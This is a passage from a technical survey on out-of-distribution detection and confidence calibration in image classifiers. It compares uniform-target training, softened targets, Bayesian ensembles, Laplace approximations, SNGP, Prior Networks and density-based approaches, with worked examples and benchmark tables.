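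A list that suits one task can also hurt performance on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 17 sets of known classes. Relative to MCM, which uses only the known labels, NegLabel lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. Each time, about 90% of the words NegLabel chose were also on its ImageNet list. Those words name things found in ordinary photographs, and few of them help to distinguish a handwritten 7 from a scribble.

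## The case for keeping what a novel input shares with known classes

Giving every outlier the same answer, whether "none of these" or 1/K for each class, discards information about which known classes the outlier resembles. A school bus is not a truck, but it is more like a truck than like a cat, and some researchers argue that a classifier's probabilities should reflect this. The argument applies to objects from new classes that resemble known ones and to unusual-looking objects from known classes.

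### Known classes in unfamiliar styles

Uniform predictions are hardest to defend when an unusual input belongs to a known class, because the classifier may well identify that class correctly. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. It classified 56.4% of them correctly, while a uniform prediction would give the right class a probability of only 10%. Assigning a probability of 0.564 to the classifier's top class and spreading the rest evenly over the other nine would give an average log loss of 1.64 on these images, compared with 2.30 for the uniform prediction.

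A mixture model loses information about what an input shares with known classes whenever it treats a new style as a new class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors often make this error because they rely heavily on changes in appearance. The paper proposes tests that include known classes in unfamiliar styles and count them as in-distribution.

The mixture formula at least keeps the trained network's top class, but training towards uniform outputs can change it. The loss of more than 10% in accuracy that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports came from comparing two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one of them trained with Outlier Exposure. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that some leading detection methods lose about 15% in accuracy when images contain even slight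 noise. They also proved a lower limit on the log loss for unusual images of known classes:

loss ≥ C − √(2D) − 2d

Here D is the average divergence between the uniform prediction and the network's outputs on new classes, d measures how differently networks can behave on the two kinds of image, and C is a constant. Training towards uniform outputs raises the limit by shrinking D. The limit is too low to matter if d is large, but Zhang and colleagues argue that d is usually modest because some outliers closely resemble known classes.

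The theorem concerns log loss, so it doesn't imply the drop in accuracy. A network that gave the right class a probability of 0.2 and each of nine others 0.089 would have a log loss of 1.61 and still classify every input correctly. Zhang and colleagues propose a training method that measures uncertainty separately for recognizing new classes and for handling noise. It matched the best detectors without losing accuracy on noisy images.

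### Softer targets for outliers

*AOE* extends the argument to new classes. It claims that uniform targets "over-soften" predictions by erasing the relations between outliers and known classes, and that this makes outliers harder to detect. Its method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction, softened by dividing the logits by a temperature T.

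Suppose a network trained on cats, dogs and trucks gives a school bus logits of 0, 0 and 3. Its prediction is 0.91 for truck. With T set to 2, the target becomes 0.69 for truck and 0.15 for each animal, whereas Outlier Exposure would use 0.33 for all three.

The loss on each surrogate outlier has one part that pulls the softened prediction towards uniform and another that pulls the ordinary prediction towards the softened one. The network uses T only during training, and learns it either jointly with its weights or in alternating steps. T must stay between 1 and 10, and in the reported runs it settled between 1.5 and 2 before falling gradually.

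The theory doesn't fully support the method's claim. The first theorem gives an upper bound on separation, defined as the average confidence on familiar images minus the average confidence on outliers. An upper bound can't show that one method separates worse than another. The average confidence on outliers also can't fall below 1/K, and uniform outputs reach that minimum, so they give the largest possible separation for a given confidence on familiar images. Any advantage of softer targets must come from elsewhere, such as better features or better behaviour on outliers absent from training.

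The second theorem shows that one training step towards a softened target shrinks the gap between the top two logits less than a step towards uniform does. For the school bus, it shrinks the gap about 38% as much. Softer targets therefore slow the shrinking, but over many steps of joint training, a flexible enough network would still end up with uniform predictions on images that only the outlier source produces, because the outlier loss is zero only when all the logits are equal.

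According to a further theorem, there is a finite temperature at which the targets are closer than uniform targets to the true relation between an outlier and the known classes. The proof defines that relation as the network's prediction plus a little noise. It therefore assumes that the network's predictions capture resemblance correctly, which a critic would question.

### Where the detection gains come from

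In the experiments, AOE did lower FPR95. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes, and each figure averages several collections of outliers:

| Known classes | Outliers | Outlier Exposure | AOE, joint | AOE, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.8% | 17.4% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.1% | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.7% | 30.1% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.8% | 46.1% | 45.7% |
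| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.6% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.2% | 33.1% | 34.6% |

The gains that *AOE* highlights, which range from 0.64 to 9.11 percentage points, use whichever version did better in each row.

For CIFAR-100, near outliers gained less than a point and far outliers almost nine. If preserving resemblance explained the improvement, one would expect near outliers to benefit most. House numbers, which have little in common with the animals, plants and household objects in CIFAR-100, account for more than three quarters of the far gain with joint training. Their FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, though it varied widely between runs.

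In a control experiment, random soft targets, which contain no information about resemblance, lowered the FPR95 on far outliers for CIFAR-100 to 50.2%, achieving about half of the gain from joint training. For CIFAR-10, their FPR95 on far outliers was 14.0%, slightly worse than that of Outlier Exposure. Resemblance may therefore explain part of the improvement, but some of it seems to come just from making the targets less uniform.

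None of this shows that AOE's probabilities are better calibrated. FPR95 and AUC depend only on the order of the scores, and the paper reports no measure of calibration.

It is also unclear what calibration would mean for a school bus. If every known class counts as wrong, 0.69 for truck is a larger error than 0.33. If people had to label the bus as a cat, dog or truck, nearly all would choose truck, and 0.69 would be the better forecast. Anyone who prefers the softer prediction has to say which outcome it is meant to forecast.

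### A fallback other than 1/K

Designers can also build relatedness into the mixture formula by replacing 1/K with a general fallback distribution q(y):

p(y|x) = p(in|x) × p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) × q(y)

If q must be the same for every outlier, the best choice under log loss is the frequency of each class among the outliers' labels. Write π_k for the frequency of class k. The average loss of q on outliers is

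−Σ π_k ln q_k = −Σ π_k ln π_k + Σ π_k ln(π_k / q_k)

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals π. With two classes at 90% and 10%, the best constant prediction has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for the uniform prediction.

Unlike a uniform fallback, this one can change the class that the model names. Suppose the classes are "healthy" and "diseased", q is (0.9, 0.1), the trained prediction is (0.1, 0.9) and p(in|x) is 0.3. The output is then

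- 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 for "healthy", and
- 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for "diseased".

A uniform fallback would have given "diseased" a probability of 0.62 and the other class 0.38, so "diseased" would have remained the top answer. With these numbers, the answer switches whenever p(in|x) is below 0.5. If q and p(in|x) are accurate, the switch makes the model right more often, but it also means that users are reassured when they would otherwise have been warned of disease.

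Letting the fallback depend on the input can avoid the switch. A softened copy of the trained prediction, like AOE's target, ranks the classes in the same order, so mixing it in can't change the top class. But a low p(in|x) then no longer guarantees low confidence. With p(in|x) at 0.2, the school bus would get a confidence of 0.74 for truck, compared with 0.45 under a uniform fallback. Softening the prediction by dividing its logits by a constant also doesn't stop a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1 far from the data, so CCU and ProoD would lose their guarantees.

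### The constant that networks drift towards

Ordinary training may already provide a fallback of this kind, because Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the class frequencies. They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple model to distinguish each test set from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the predictions usually were to those frequencies.

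Kang and colleagues' theory helps reconcile this drift with the growing confidence of ReLU networks as inputs get larger. It covers only inputs with a length of at most 1 and ReLU networks with no bias terms except possibly one at the end. Before any such bias is added, scaling the input by α scales the output by α.

Such a network responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those that the training inputs use. Suppose an unfamiliar input points elsewhere, so its signal reaches the last layer at 1% of the usual strength. The fixed term then dominates, and the prediction is close to the constant. Multiplying the input by 1,000 raises the signal to ten times the usual strength, and the network becomes highly confident.

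The drift isn't guaranteed even for inputs of ordinary size. In the theory, the fixed term matches the class frequencies only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same class balance as the rest. In one experiment, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs moved away from the constant and predicted higher ages when the images contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

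They also used the drift by training networks to predict the reward for each action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant predictions are 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on them abstains. As images became less familiar, these networks abstained more often and got higher rewards than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained. Because the fallback is a cautious action, nobody has to decide what probabilities an outlier should get.

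### When the outliers include known classes

Large collections of surrogate outliers often contain some images of known classes. Choi and colleagues analysed the effect of training a network towards uniform predictions on these images too. Their method, Data-Driven Confidence Minimization, uses unlabelled images of both known and new classes, similar to those the classifier will receive in use. It trains the network towards uniform predictions on all of them while continuing ordinary training on labelled images.

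For an image of a new class, the best output is uniform. For an image of a known class that appears in both sets, the two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions, and the best probability for class k is

(p_k + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

where p_k is the true probability of class k and λ is the weight of the uniform term. With ten classes and λ at 0.5, an unmistakable truck gets a confidence of 0.70 and an object from a new class gets 0.10, so a threshold can still separate them. The 0.70 is too low for an image that the network always classifies correctly. Choi and colleagues present it as a lower bound on the true confidence, which they think suits systems that can abstain.

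The result holds only if the images of known classes in the unlabelled set also appear in the labelled set. If the unlabelled set contains sketches of trucks and the labelled set has only photographs, no labelled example directly counteracts the training that pushes predictions on the sketches towards uniform. This may help explain why Outlier Exposure can reduce accuracy on known classes in unfamiliar styles.

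With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the method averaged an FPR95 of 2.6% on four collections of outliers, compared with 59.4% for Outlier Exposure. The comparison is uneven because the method used other images from the same four collections in training. Its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 73.9% for an ordinary network.

Related outliers were much harder. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes served as outliers for the other half, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 71.8%, while FPR95 improved only from 68.8% to 67.3%. The same test on CIFAR-10 went better, with FPR95 falling from 78.6% to 66.0% and accuracy falling by 0.9 points.

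Training towards uniform predictions doesn't always hurt performance on unusual images of known classes. In another version of the method, Choi and colleagues lowered confidence only on validation images that the classifier had misclassified. Accuracy on tissue images from two hospitals absent from training rose from 63.1% to 78.7%. Training on the validation images with their correct labels raised it to only 72.8%, but gave much higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals (98.3% against 80.6%).

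### Where errors are costly

Defenders of uniform predictions reply that resemblance is too unreliable to act on when mistakes are serious. A network learns the features that distinguish its known classes, and an outlier can have those features by accident. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a cat–dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the image contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. The network that read noise as wrinkles may have made the same kind of mistake.

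Even a real resemblance can mislead. In the same paper, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced internal features for dogs that overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a detector based on those features had an AUC of only 53.7%. Cat is the closest of the three classes to dog, but a vet choosing a drug would be better off with no answer than with "cat".

How useful a resemblance is depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kang and colleagues' rewards, naming a class is worthwhile only if it has more than a 0.8 chance of being right, so a forecast of 0.69 for truck wouldn't justify naming it, even if the forecast were accurate. Choi and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector moved to a new hospital, where deferring to a human expert may be better than relying on the model.

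*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) extends this reasoning to known classes. Changes in appearance range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and the paper acknowledges that there is no agreed boundary between them. Naturally occurring artefacts greatly reduced accuracy in its experiments, and it recommends flagging such images and discarding the predictions. It notes that privacy rules and practical limits often prevent medical researchers from collecting training images that cover every artefact. The case for keeping the trained prediction on images with artefacts depends on how accurate the classifier still is, even though it was trained on the correct class.

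## The case for deriving low confidence from doubt about the model

A uniform prediction, a "none of these" class and a softened target all require a designer to decide how to treat outliers. Bayesian methods can avoid that decision by averaging the predictions of many networks that fit the training data. Confidence should then be low wherever those networks disagree, and nobody has to specify what outliers look like or how to label them.

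### Averaging over the networks that fit

Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, θ. A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. It starts with a prior, which says how plausible each set of weights is before any data arrives. Multiplying the prior by the probability that each set of weights gives to the training labels, then rescaling, produces the posterior p(θ|D), where D is the training data. The output is the average prediction under the posterior:

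p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods average the predictions of a sample of M networks. A deep ensemble trains the same design several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times and switches off a random set of units each time.

Where there is no data, the average depends entirely on the prior. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, show this with simple counts. Suppose that s of the N fruits seen so far at some weight were grapefruits. Under a standard family of priors with strength a, the probability that the next one is a grapefruit is

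(s + a) / (N + 2a)

With a = 1, this probability is 1/2 before any fruit arrives and 2/3 after one grapefruit. With a close to 0, a single grapefruit raises it almost to 1. After thousands of fruits, the choice of a hardly matters. So Bayesian methods still need an assumption about novel inputs, but they make it in the prior instead of in a description of outliers. For a neural network, it is hard to tell what a prior over millions of weights implies about tractors.

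### Ambiguity and disagreement

A set of networks contains information that its average doesn't. The entropy of the average prediction splits exactly into two parts:

H[p(y|x, D)] = average of H[p(y|x, θ)] + I[y; θ]

The average entropy on the right, often called aleatoric uncertainty, measures how uncertain the individual networks' predictions are. The last term, the mutual information between label and weights, is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which network is right. It measures disagreement among the networks, and researchers often call it epistemic uncertainty.

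| Two networks' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The average is the same in every row, but the right response may differ. More training data could resolve the disagreement between the networks in the top row. In the bottom row, both networks give even odds, as with a 200-gram fruit that could be a lemon or a grapefruit, and more data of the same kind won't help.

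When a mixture model gives the same probabilities to a familiar but ambiguous input and a novel one, its output doesn't show which is which. If the theory is right, disagreement between models should distinguish the novel input.

### Does disagreement single out novel inputs?

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that it doesn't do so reliably, partly on mathematical grounds. The average of M probabilities lies between 1/M of the largest and the largest itself. Taking logarithms and averaging over the classes shows that the entropy of an ensemble of M networks lies within a band of width ln M. Disagreement among the networks is also at most ln M, because finding out which one is right can't convey more information than that.

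Suppose five networks each put all their probability on a different one of ten classes. Their average prediction gives 0.2 to each of five classes and has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, compared with 2.30 for a uniform prediction. This gap grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the five networks would still give a confidence of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for a uniform prediction.

The bound is a limited problem. With two classes, two networks that confidently predict opposite classes can average to a uniform prediction. Sampling more networks raises the bound, and individual networks can also be unsure. The bound applies equally to familiar and novel images, so it doesn't prevent outliers from ranking as more uncertain than familiar ones. The more serious problem is that all the networks may make the same confident mistake, which leaves no disagreement to measure.

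Aldomà and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a set that was 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers, which served as outliers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images, and disagreement among the networks was not systematically higher on the house numbers. The researchers then discarded images in order of each score and measured accuracy on the rest. Disagreement performed worst, behind both average entropy and the ensemble's plain confidence.

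These networks classified only about 68% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% for the networks in the ProoD experiments. Weak networks probably disagree about many familiar images, which makes outliers harder to detect. But Malinin and Gales found a similar result in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) with a network whose error rate was only 8%. They used Monte Carlo dropout to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and measured an AUC of 83.7% for disagreement and 89.6% for confidence. On two other sets of outliers, the two scores were within a point of each other.

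*Position* also reports that the two parts of the entropy rise and fall together across images, so many users are wrong to assume they are independent. One of its experiments fits the theory better. When the researchers swapped a growing share of the "cat" and "dog" labels in the training data, average entropy rose and disagreement stayed about the same, as they should, since swapped labels make the task itself noisier.

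Other ways of measuring the spread of predictions may not help much. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), a deep ensemble detected outliers with an AUC of 65.8% using mutual information and 66.3% using the standard deviation of its predictions. A single network scored exactly 50% on both measures, which suggests that the standard deviation also reflects only differences between networks. The paper instead takes the ensemble's similar scores as evidence that total variance works as well as the part due to disagreement between networks.

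Bayesian averaging has worked better when training data is scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, used at most 5,000 training images of digits or CIFAR-10 objects, and Bayesian detection scores beat the corresponding ordinary ones. The benefit should be largest in this setting, because many different networks fit a small training set. But their new scores use the average logits, so the result supports averaging more than using disagreement between networks as a signal.

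### When every network extrapolates alike

Networks of the same design can agree on inputs far from the data for reasons unrelated to evidence. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the data in almost every direction, and an ensemble of such networks can do the same. Liu and colleagues observe that ensembles mainly add uncertainty near the boundaries between classes and may leave confidence far from the data unchanged.

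Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on artificial data with two classes of points scattered around a centre. The classes differed only in how far their points tended to lie from the centre, so the researchers could calculate the true class probabilities at any distance. Four methods used ReLU networks: a plain ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, which outputs a distribution over predictions. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the density of the data.

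All six models were reasonably well calibrated where training data was plentiful. The researchers then tested them on points 700 to 1,000 from the centre, whereas nearly all the training points lay within about 30. At those distances, the neural networks mostly gave one class a probability of about 1, with an estimated uncertainty of about 0. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty. The density model was also highly uncertain, but its probabilities drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors. The researchers tried many network sizes and training settings, but the networks that avoided extreme predictions had generally failed to learn the task.

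Extreme predictions were sometimes right. At the edge of one dataset, the true probabilities were also extreme, and the networks matched them almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process's predictions were not extreme enough. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their three simple datasets, and they did not test a neural network with an explicit distribution over its weights.

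### How far a little doubt lowers confidence

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses that missing case using the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the trained weights. The curve is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly make the training labels less probable, and wide in the others. Designers can apply the approximation to a network that is already trained, and can restrict it to the last layer to save computation.

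With two classes, the logit then has a mean m and a variance v, and the averaged probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the two-class form of softmax. The sign of m doesn't change, so neither does the predicted class. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance. The standard deviation √v does too, because doubt about a slope matters more the further one extrapolates. Their ratio settles at a constant, so confidence levels off below 1.

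How far below depends on how uncertain the weights are. The kitchen scale's logit gap rises by 0.04 per gram above 200 grams. Suppose this slope has a standard deviation of 0.02:

| On the scale | No doubt about the slope | Uncertain slope | Uncertain slope plus cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 g, a typical grapefruit | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 g, a melon | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
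| 5 kg, a pumpkin | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 100 kg, a person | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Doubt about the slope removes the near-certainty, but the classifier is still more confident about a melon than about a real grapefruit. Doubling the standard deviation would lower its confidence about the melon to 0.83, but would also lower its confidence about the grapefruit to 0.81.

The theorems cover only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with more than two. The table shows average confidence. The far outliers are noise images scaled up by a factor of 2,000, and "All layers" means a Laplace approximation over the whole network.

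| Known classes | Images | Ordinary network | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Own test images | 97.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Own test images | 81.2% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |
| Digits | Own test images | 99.2% | 98.4% | 92.9% |
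| Digits | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |

The last-layer method works very well on noise for the CIFAR networks but fails completely for the digit network. With ordinary outliers, it mostly lowers confidence on familiar and novel inputs alike, so the AUC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

These results also relied on surrogate outliers. Confidence far from the data depends on the variance of the prior, and Kristiadi and colleagues chose that variance to keep confidence high on validation images and low on uniform noise. They explain that tuning it on familiar data alone would be inadequate, because such data only reflects how the model behaves nearby. This method relies on outliers much less than Outlier Exposure does, because it uses them to tune only one number, but its low confidence is not derived by purely Bayesian means.

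A second paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), traces the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond some distance no further units switch on, so the variance grows only with the square of distance. The paper adds an infinite series of imaginary ReLU units, each switching on further out than the last and each with an uncertain slope that averages zero. The mean logit stays the same, but the variance now grows with the cube of distance, which is fast enough to eventually outweigh the mean, so the prediction tends to 1/K for each class.

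The last column for the kitchen scale adds a variance of (d/200)³, where d is the distance in grams from 200. Confidence falls towards 0.5, but slowly. The designers choose the size of the added variance, which affects how soon confidence falls.

### Making confidence depend on distance

Liu and colleagues' SNGP gets a similar result from a single network. Their worst-case argument for uniform predictions requires a model that can measure how far an input is from its training data. An ordinary output layer can't measure this, because its logits measure distance from the boundary between classes. SNGP changes both the output layer and the layers before it.

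The new output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. Let h and h′ be the values that two inputs produce in the last hidden layer. The correlation between their logits is

exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

so similar inputs get similar logits. If an input is far from every training example, its correlation with all of them is close to zero and the training labels hardly influence it. Its mean logits return to the prior mean of zero, which makes the prediction uniform, and its variance rises to a maximum.

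In Kristiadi and colleagues' networks, the variance must grow fast enough to offset a growing logit, but a Gaussian process's logit shrinks far from the training data. SNGP approximates the process with a fixed set of random cosine functions and puts a Laplace approximation on the weights that combine them, so it can make a prediction in one pass through the network.

This works only if novel inputs are still far from familiar ones in the last hidden layer. But ordinary training often maps quite different inputs to almost the same point, a failure known as feature collapse. For example, a classifier that distinguishes trucks from cats by whether they have wheels may represent a tractor and a truck identically.

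SNGP counters this with spectral normalization. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor α < 1, then a stack of n blocks multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. To keep α small, SNGP estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector during training, and scales the matrix down whenever that factor exceeds a limit.

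The guarantee is loose. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, distances could shrink to a thousandth of their original size or grow 58-fold. The guarantee also assumes that the hidden layers have as many dimensions as the input, which is rarely true. A strict limit makes the network less able to learn, so Liu and colleagues tune the limit and aim to preserve distances only approximately.

In a demonstration on two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, the network with only spectral normalization was still confident far from the data. With only the Gaussian process, it was still confident near a cluster of outliers, because the hidden layers had collapsed. The full model, with both, was confident only around the crescents.

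On image and text benchmarks, SNGP consistently beat other single-network methods in accuracy, calibration and outlier detection. Ensembles of SNGP networks did better still. Liu and colleagues found that the scale of the Gaussian process's variance affected calibration but hardly affected detection, since multiplying all the uncertainty scores by a constant doesn't change their order.

### A distribution over predictions

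Malinin and Gales wanted to distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones without running many networks. Their Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictions with one positive parameter α_c per class. The average probability of class c is α_c/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of the parameters. A larger α_0 concentrates the distribution around that average.

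With two classes, parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5). The distribution with (1, 1) is flat, so every prediction from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is equally plausible, which suits a novel input. The distribution with (100, 100) peaks sharply at (0.5, 0.5), which suits a familiar fruit of 200 grams. Splitting the entropy gives a disagreement of 0.19 for the flat distribution and 0.002 for the peaked one.

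An ordinary network already computes something like these parameters. If α_c is e raised to the logit of class c, the average prediction is the softmax output. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies α_0 by about 20 but doesn't change the softmax output. A Prior Network uses α_0 to represent how familiar an input is.

The network has to learn what the level should be, so Malinin and Gales train it towards a sharp distribution on labelled examples and a flat one on surrogate outliers. They justify the flat target by the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. The average prediction for an outlier is then 1/K for each class, as in the mixture model, and is similarly stipulated. The Prior Network adds a second quantity that records why the prediction is uniform.

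That quantity matters most when familiar inputs are themselves ambiguous. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to images of digits, in both training and testing, and tried to separate them from handwritten characters of other alphabets. Differential entropy, in the last row, is highest when the Dirichlet distribution is flat:

| Score | AUC without noise | AUC with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, total entropy | 98.8% | 58.4% |
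| Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Prior Network, total entropy | 100.0% | 51.8% |
| Prior Network, disagreement | 99.5% | 22.3% |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 100.0% | 99.8% |

With noise, total entropy barely separates digits from outliers because it is high on both. Differential entropy works almost as well as it does without noise. But the Prior Network's disagreement score does far worse than chance, so a representation that can separate novelty from ambiguity helps only if the right score is used to summarize it.

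Without training on outliers, models with Dirichlet outputs can be confident on them, just as softmax models can. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) show that a standard evidential model trained on two crescents like those in the SNGP demonstration is uncertain mainly along the boundary between the classes and confident on outliers. To fix this, they multiply the logits by a number s(x) between 0 and 1 before computing the Dirichlet parameters. This number depends on how densely training examples surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. When s(x) is 0, every parameter is 1 and the distribution is flat. They prove that predictions become uniform far from the data. This low confidence comes from a density estimate, much as it does in CCU.

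### Outliers as a question with no answer

All these methods treat a novel input as one with a correct answer that the model hasn't learned. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, object that such an input often has no correct answer. A person asked whether a photograph of a radio shows a cat or a dog has no doubt that it shows a radio. The question makes no sense, and anyone forced to answer it can only pick at random. Every good model should therefore give cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each, so the disagreement part of the entropy split should be zero.

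They derive this from the way people build datasets. Suppose S annotators label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If each annotator chooses class y with probability p_y, then

- the image enters the dataset with label y with probability p_y^S, and
- the annotators fail to agree with probability 1 − Σ p_y^S.

Annotators never disagree when one class has probability 1, and they are most likely to disagree when every class has probability 1/K. The usual Bayesian account does not specify how an outlier should change the posterior. In the annotator model, an outlier is an image on which the annotators would have disagreed, so it is evidence for weights that give it a spread-out prediction. This gives training towards uniform outputs on outliers a Bayesian justification.

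The derivation is a weaker justification for Outlier Exposure than it first seems. It mainly rules out confident predictions on outliers, whereas Outlier Exposure trains the model to give every class a probability of 1/K. Wang and Aitchison set S to 10. With ten classes, if each annotator chooses "truck" with probability 0.6, there is already a 99.4% chance that they fail to agree, so moving from 0.6 to a uniform prediction barely improves the fit. Wang and Aitchison's model also learns an offset that adjusts how common outliers are, though, and this can strengthen the pull towards uniform.

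The method did well in their tests, which used small ImageNet photographs as surrogate outliers. The table gives AUCs:

| Known classes | Outliers | Bayesian network | Outlier Exposure | Wang and Aitchison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.4% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.4% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 76.0% | 75.2% | 85.1% |

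The Bayesian network in the comparison was trained without outliers, and Outlier Exposure did not average over weights. Wang and Aitchison did not test their new loss without averaging, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the loss and how much from the averaging. Outlier Exposure also did better against house numbers in Meinke and Hein's tests, which used different surrogates.

This account fits a radio shown to a cat–dog classifier better than it fits a pickup truck shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. If ten annotators had to assign the pickup to one of the CIFAR-10 classes, they might all choose "truck", and the model would then treat it as an ordinary training image.

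### Modelling inputs as well as labels

Aldomà and colleagues conclude that no summary of label predictions can fully represent novelty. Both parts of the entropy take the input as given and ask only which label it should have. They propose modelling inputs and labels jointly:

p(x, y|D) = p(x|D) × p(y|x, D)

Here p(x|D) is the density of inputs like x under the training distribution. A classifier could then predict "truck" with probability 0.95 for an image of a tractor, while the low density marks the image as unfamiliar. Unlike the mixture, this approach needs no assumption about an outlier's label.

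In a test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, multiplying the ensemble's confidence by the true density greatly improved the order in which to discard images. The true density is not available in practice, so this result is an upper limit on the possible gain. Every house number counts as an error in that test, so a score that already separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones is bound to do well.

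The product has the same ambiguity that critics find in the mixture's output, because a low value can mean either an unfamiliar input with a clear label or a familiar one with an unclear label. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the uncertainty can't be identified from the joint distribution, so users would need to see the two factors separately.

A Bayesian can accept most of this. The density model has uncertain parameters too, and Aldomà and colleagues write p(x|D) as an average over them, just as Bayesian classifiers average over weights. They object to averaging only over models of the label. They also concede that learning an accurate density for images or text remains very difficult, even with the best generative models.

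## Can a model tell which inputs are novel?

Mixture models and classifiers with a "none of these" class both depend on p(in|x), the probability that an input is in-distribution. A network can learn to estimate p(in|x) from familiar inputs and surrogate outliers, but in use it will also receive outliers unlike any of the surrogates. Critics doubt that its estimates are meaningful for those outliers.

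Aldomà and colleagues propose modeling the density of familiar inputs instead of using surrogates. But even a perfect model of that density would not determine which inputs are novel.

### Density compares inputs with noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that ranking images by density is equivalent to telling familiar images apart from uniform noise, in which every pixel takes a random value. Uniform noise produces all possible images equally often, so its density is 1 everywhere. If there are λ noise images for every familiar one, the best discriminator between the two gives x a probability of being familiar of

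p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ)

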